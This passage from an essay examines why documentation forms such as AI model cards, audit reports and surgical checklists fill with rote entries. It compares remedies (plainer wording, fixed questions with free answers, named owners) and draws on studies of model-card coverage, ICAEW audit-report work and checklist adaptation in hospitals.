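Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show long-term effects, which matter most for fluency. An explanation that helps someone write their first card will probably go unread by the fiftieth. A warning about empty sections could even encourage box-ticking, because entering "not applicable" dismisses it. A better test would be to give the tool to people who write cards every week and, after a year, compare their cards with those of colleagues without it.

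### Cutting the stock phrases

Some rote text comes from rules and legal caution, and reminding the author won't remove it. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, set up an Auditor Reporting Lab to find clearer ways to write audit reports. It also commissioned Veronika Koller, a linguist at Lancaster University with no significant knowledge of auditing, to read eight long reports. Koller found a lot of hedging, many statements about what the audit had not done, and phrases that advertised the auditor's expertise.

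ICAEW suggests plainer wording. "We performed an extensive reassessment of our audit and fraud risks" becomes "we reassessed our audit and fraud risks". Instead of beginning "To the best of our knowledge and belief, we assert that", the firm would simply state that it provided no prohibited services.

These versions are easier to read but contain no more information about the company. "We reassessed our fraud risks" would fit any audit, just as the longer sentence did. The second change may make the report less accurate, since an auditor can't be certain that no office anywhere provided a prohibited service. ICAEW accepts that many hedges describe real uncertainty and that only regulators can simplify the wording they require.

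ICAEW's *Rethinking the auditor's report* gives more promising examples. Some auditors now explain what they did differently from last year, or why a matter is no longer a key audit matter. Some say whether they found management's forecasts optimistic, cautious or somewhere in between. The packaging company's auditor would have to say what had become of the lost customer before dropping the subject. Auditors can't reuse last year's paragraph to explain what has changed since then, although "our approach is unchanged" could become a stock phrase.

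ICAEW chose these examples as good practice but did not test whether readers learned more from them. The goodwill study by Küster and colleagues provides some indirect support, since the sentences most useful for predicting write-downs were those about how managers and auditors had used their judgement. The drawback for the auditor is having to commit to a view that may turn out to be wrong.

### What might a looser format lose?

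One objection to redesigning a format is that a fixed one lets readers compare documents and prevents authors from quietly leaving out awkward parts. If every hospital, auditor or AI developer adapts the form to suit itself, both advantages may disappear.

Singapore General took this objection seriously. Its specialists wanted their own versions of the checklist, but the project team refused. The team argued that people may have to work with colleagues they don't know in an emergency, and that it helps if everyone expects the same questions. It also argued that nobody can tell in advance when a question will matter.

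Evidence from AI documentation partly supports the objection. Bhat and colleagues compared 102 documents that adopted the idea of a model card, or appeared under that label, with 30 free-form ones. The free-form documents explained what a model was for about as well, but they rarely mentioned ethics. Their writers may have left it out because it was the subject most likely to embarrass them, or because it interested them least.

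A standard format didn't prevent the omission either. Hugging Face labels every model's description a "Model Card" and offers a guide to writing one, yet only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards in the sample discussed ethics or bias. Cards from companies and from authors who had chosen the template themselves covered the subject more often, but usually in vague terms. This suggests that a template does little to protect readers when nobody enforces it.

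The loss also depends on what people change. Turley and colleagues describe two teams that moved the question about blood loss. A New Zealand team moved it to the time out, when surgeons are more likely to join in. A British team moved it to a meeting before the operation, because matching blood for a transfusion takes about an hour. Both teams still ask the question, so an auditor can compare the answers.

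Deleting questions is riskier. Another New Zealand team removed the question about whether anyone had checked the anaesthetic machine, because a particular person already had that job and staff found the question slightly insulting. That may well have been sensible. But the staff in Addis Ababa were just as confident that they didn't need to count sponges in most operations, and a team that deletes whatever it finds pointless might delete the sponge count.

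Some changes to a format make documents easier to compare. Asking "What is the estimated blood loss?" gives a hospital figures it can compare across a thousand operations, whereas "significant" means something different to each surgeon. The hospital does lose the comparison with its older records. Comparability is also little use if the entries are uninformative. If a hundred workshops all write "local exhaust ventilation in place", their entries are easy to compare, but an inspector can't tell which workshop has the short arm.

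A sensible compromise is to fix the questions but not the wording of the answers. Authors could add questions freely but would have to justify leaving one out, much as California requires developers to justify what they remove from their published documents. Free wording is harder for a computer to compare, so regulators would need more people to read the answers.

### Which remedy fits which cause?

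| Cause of thin entries | Remedy that fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The author remembers the usual answer | Have a colleague ask about this case, or change the question to require a fresh figure | The author may learn a stock reply |
| Staff think a question is pointless | Explain it, or let them help to revise it | They may drop a question that matters |
| Nobody has the job of answering | Give each part to a named person | That person still has to look |
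| Managers reward complete forms | Score engagement as well as coverage | Somebody has to watch, and people can act engaged |
| The author doesn't know what a section is for | Put explanations and examples in the tool | Practised authors may ignore them |
| The author copies last year's text | Require an account of what has changed | "No change" is easy to write |
| Rules prescribe the wording | Get the regulator to cut it | Shorter text may still say nothing about the case |

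Other causes need different remedies. Changing audit firms can replace a stale house style, scoring forecasts against outcomes gives forecasters feedback they would otherwise lack, and outside reviewers with private access can find what a developer has kept out of its public report. If the author has too many forms and too little time, most of the remedies in the table will make the problem worse, and the best remedy is probably to abolish some of the forms. Text that repeats because the facts are the same doesn't need fixing.

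A manager who doesn't know the cause can start by asking the practised author whether the extractor reaches the end of bench three. If the author says "no" straight away, they already knew and left it out, so another reminder to think won't help. The manager should find out whether the author was short of time, afraid of blame or convinced that nobody reads the form. If the author has to go and look, the question is worth asking before the next form is due.
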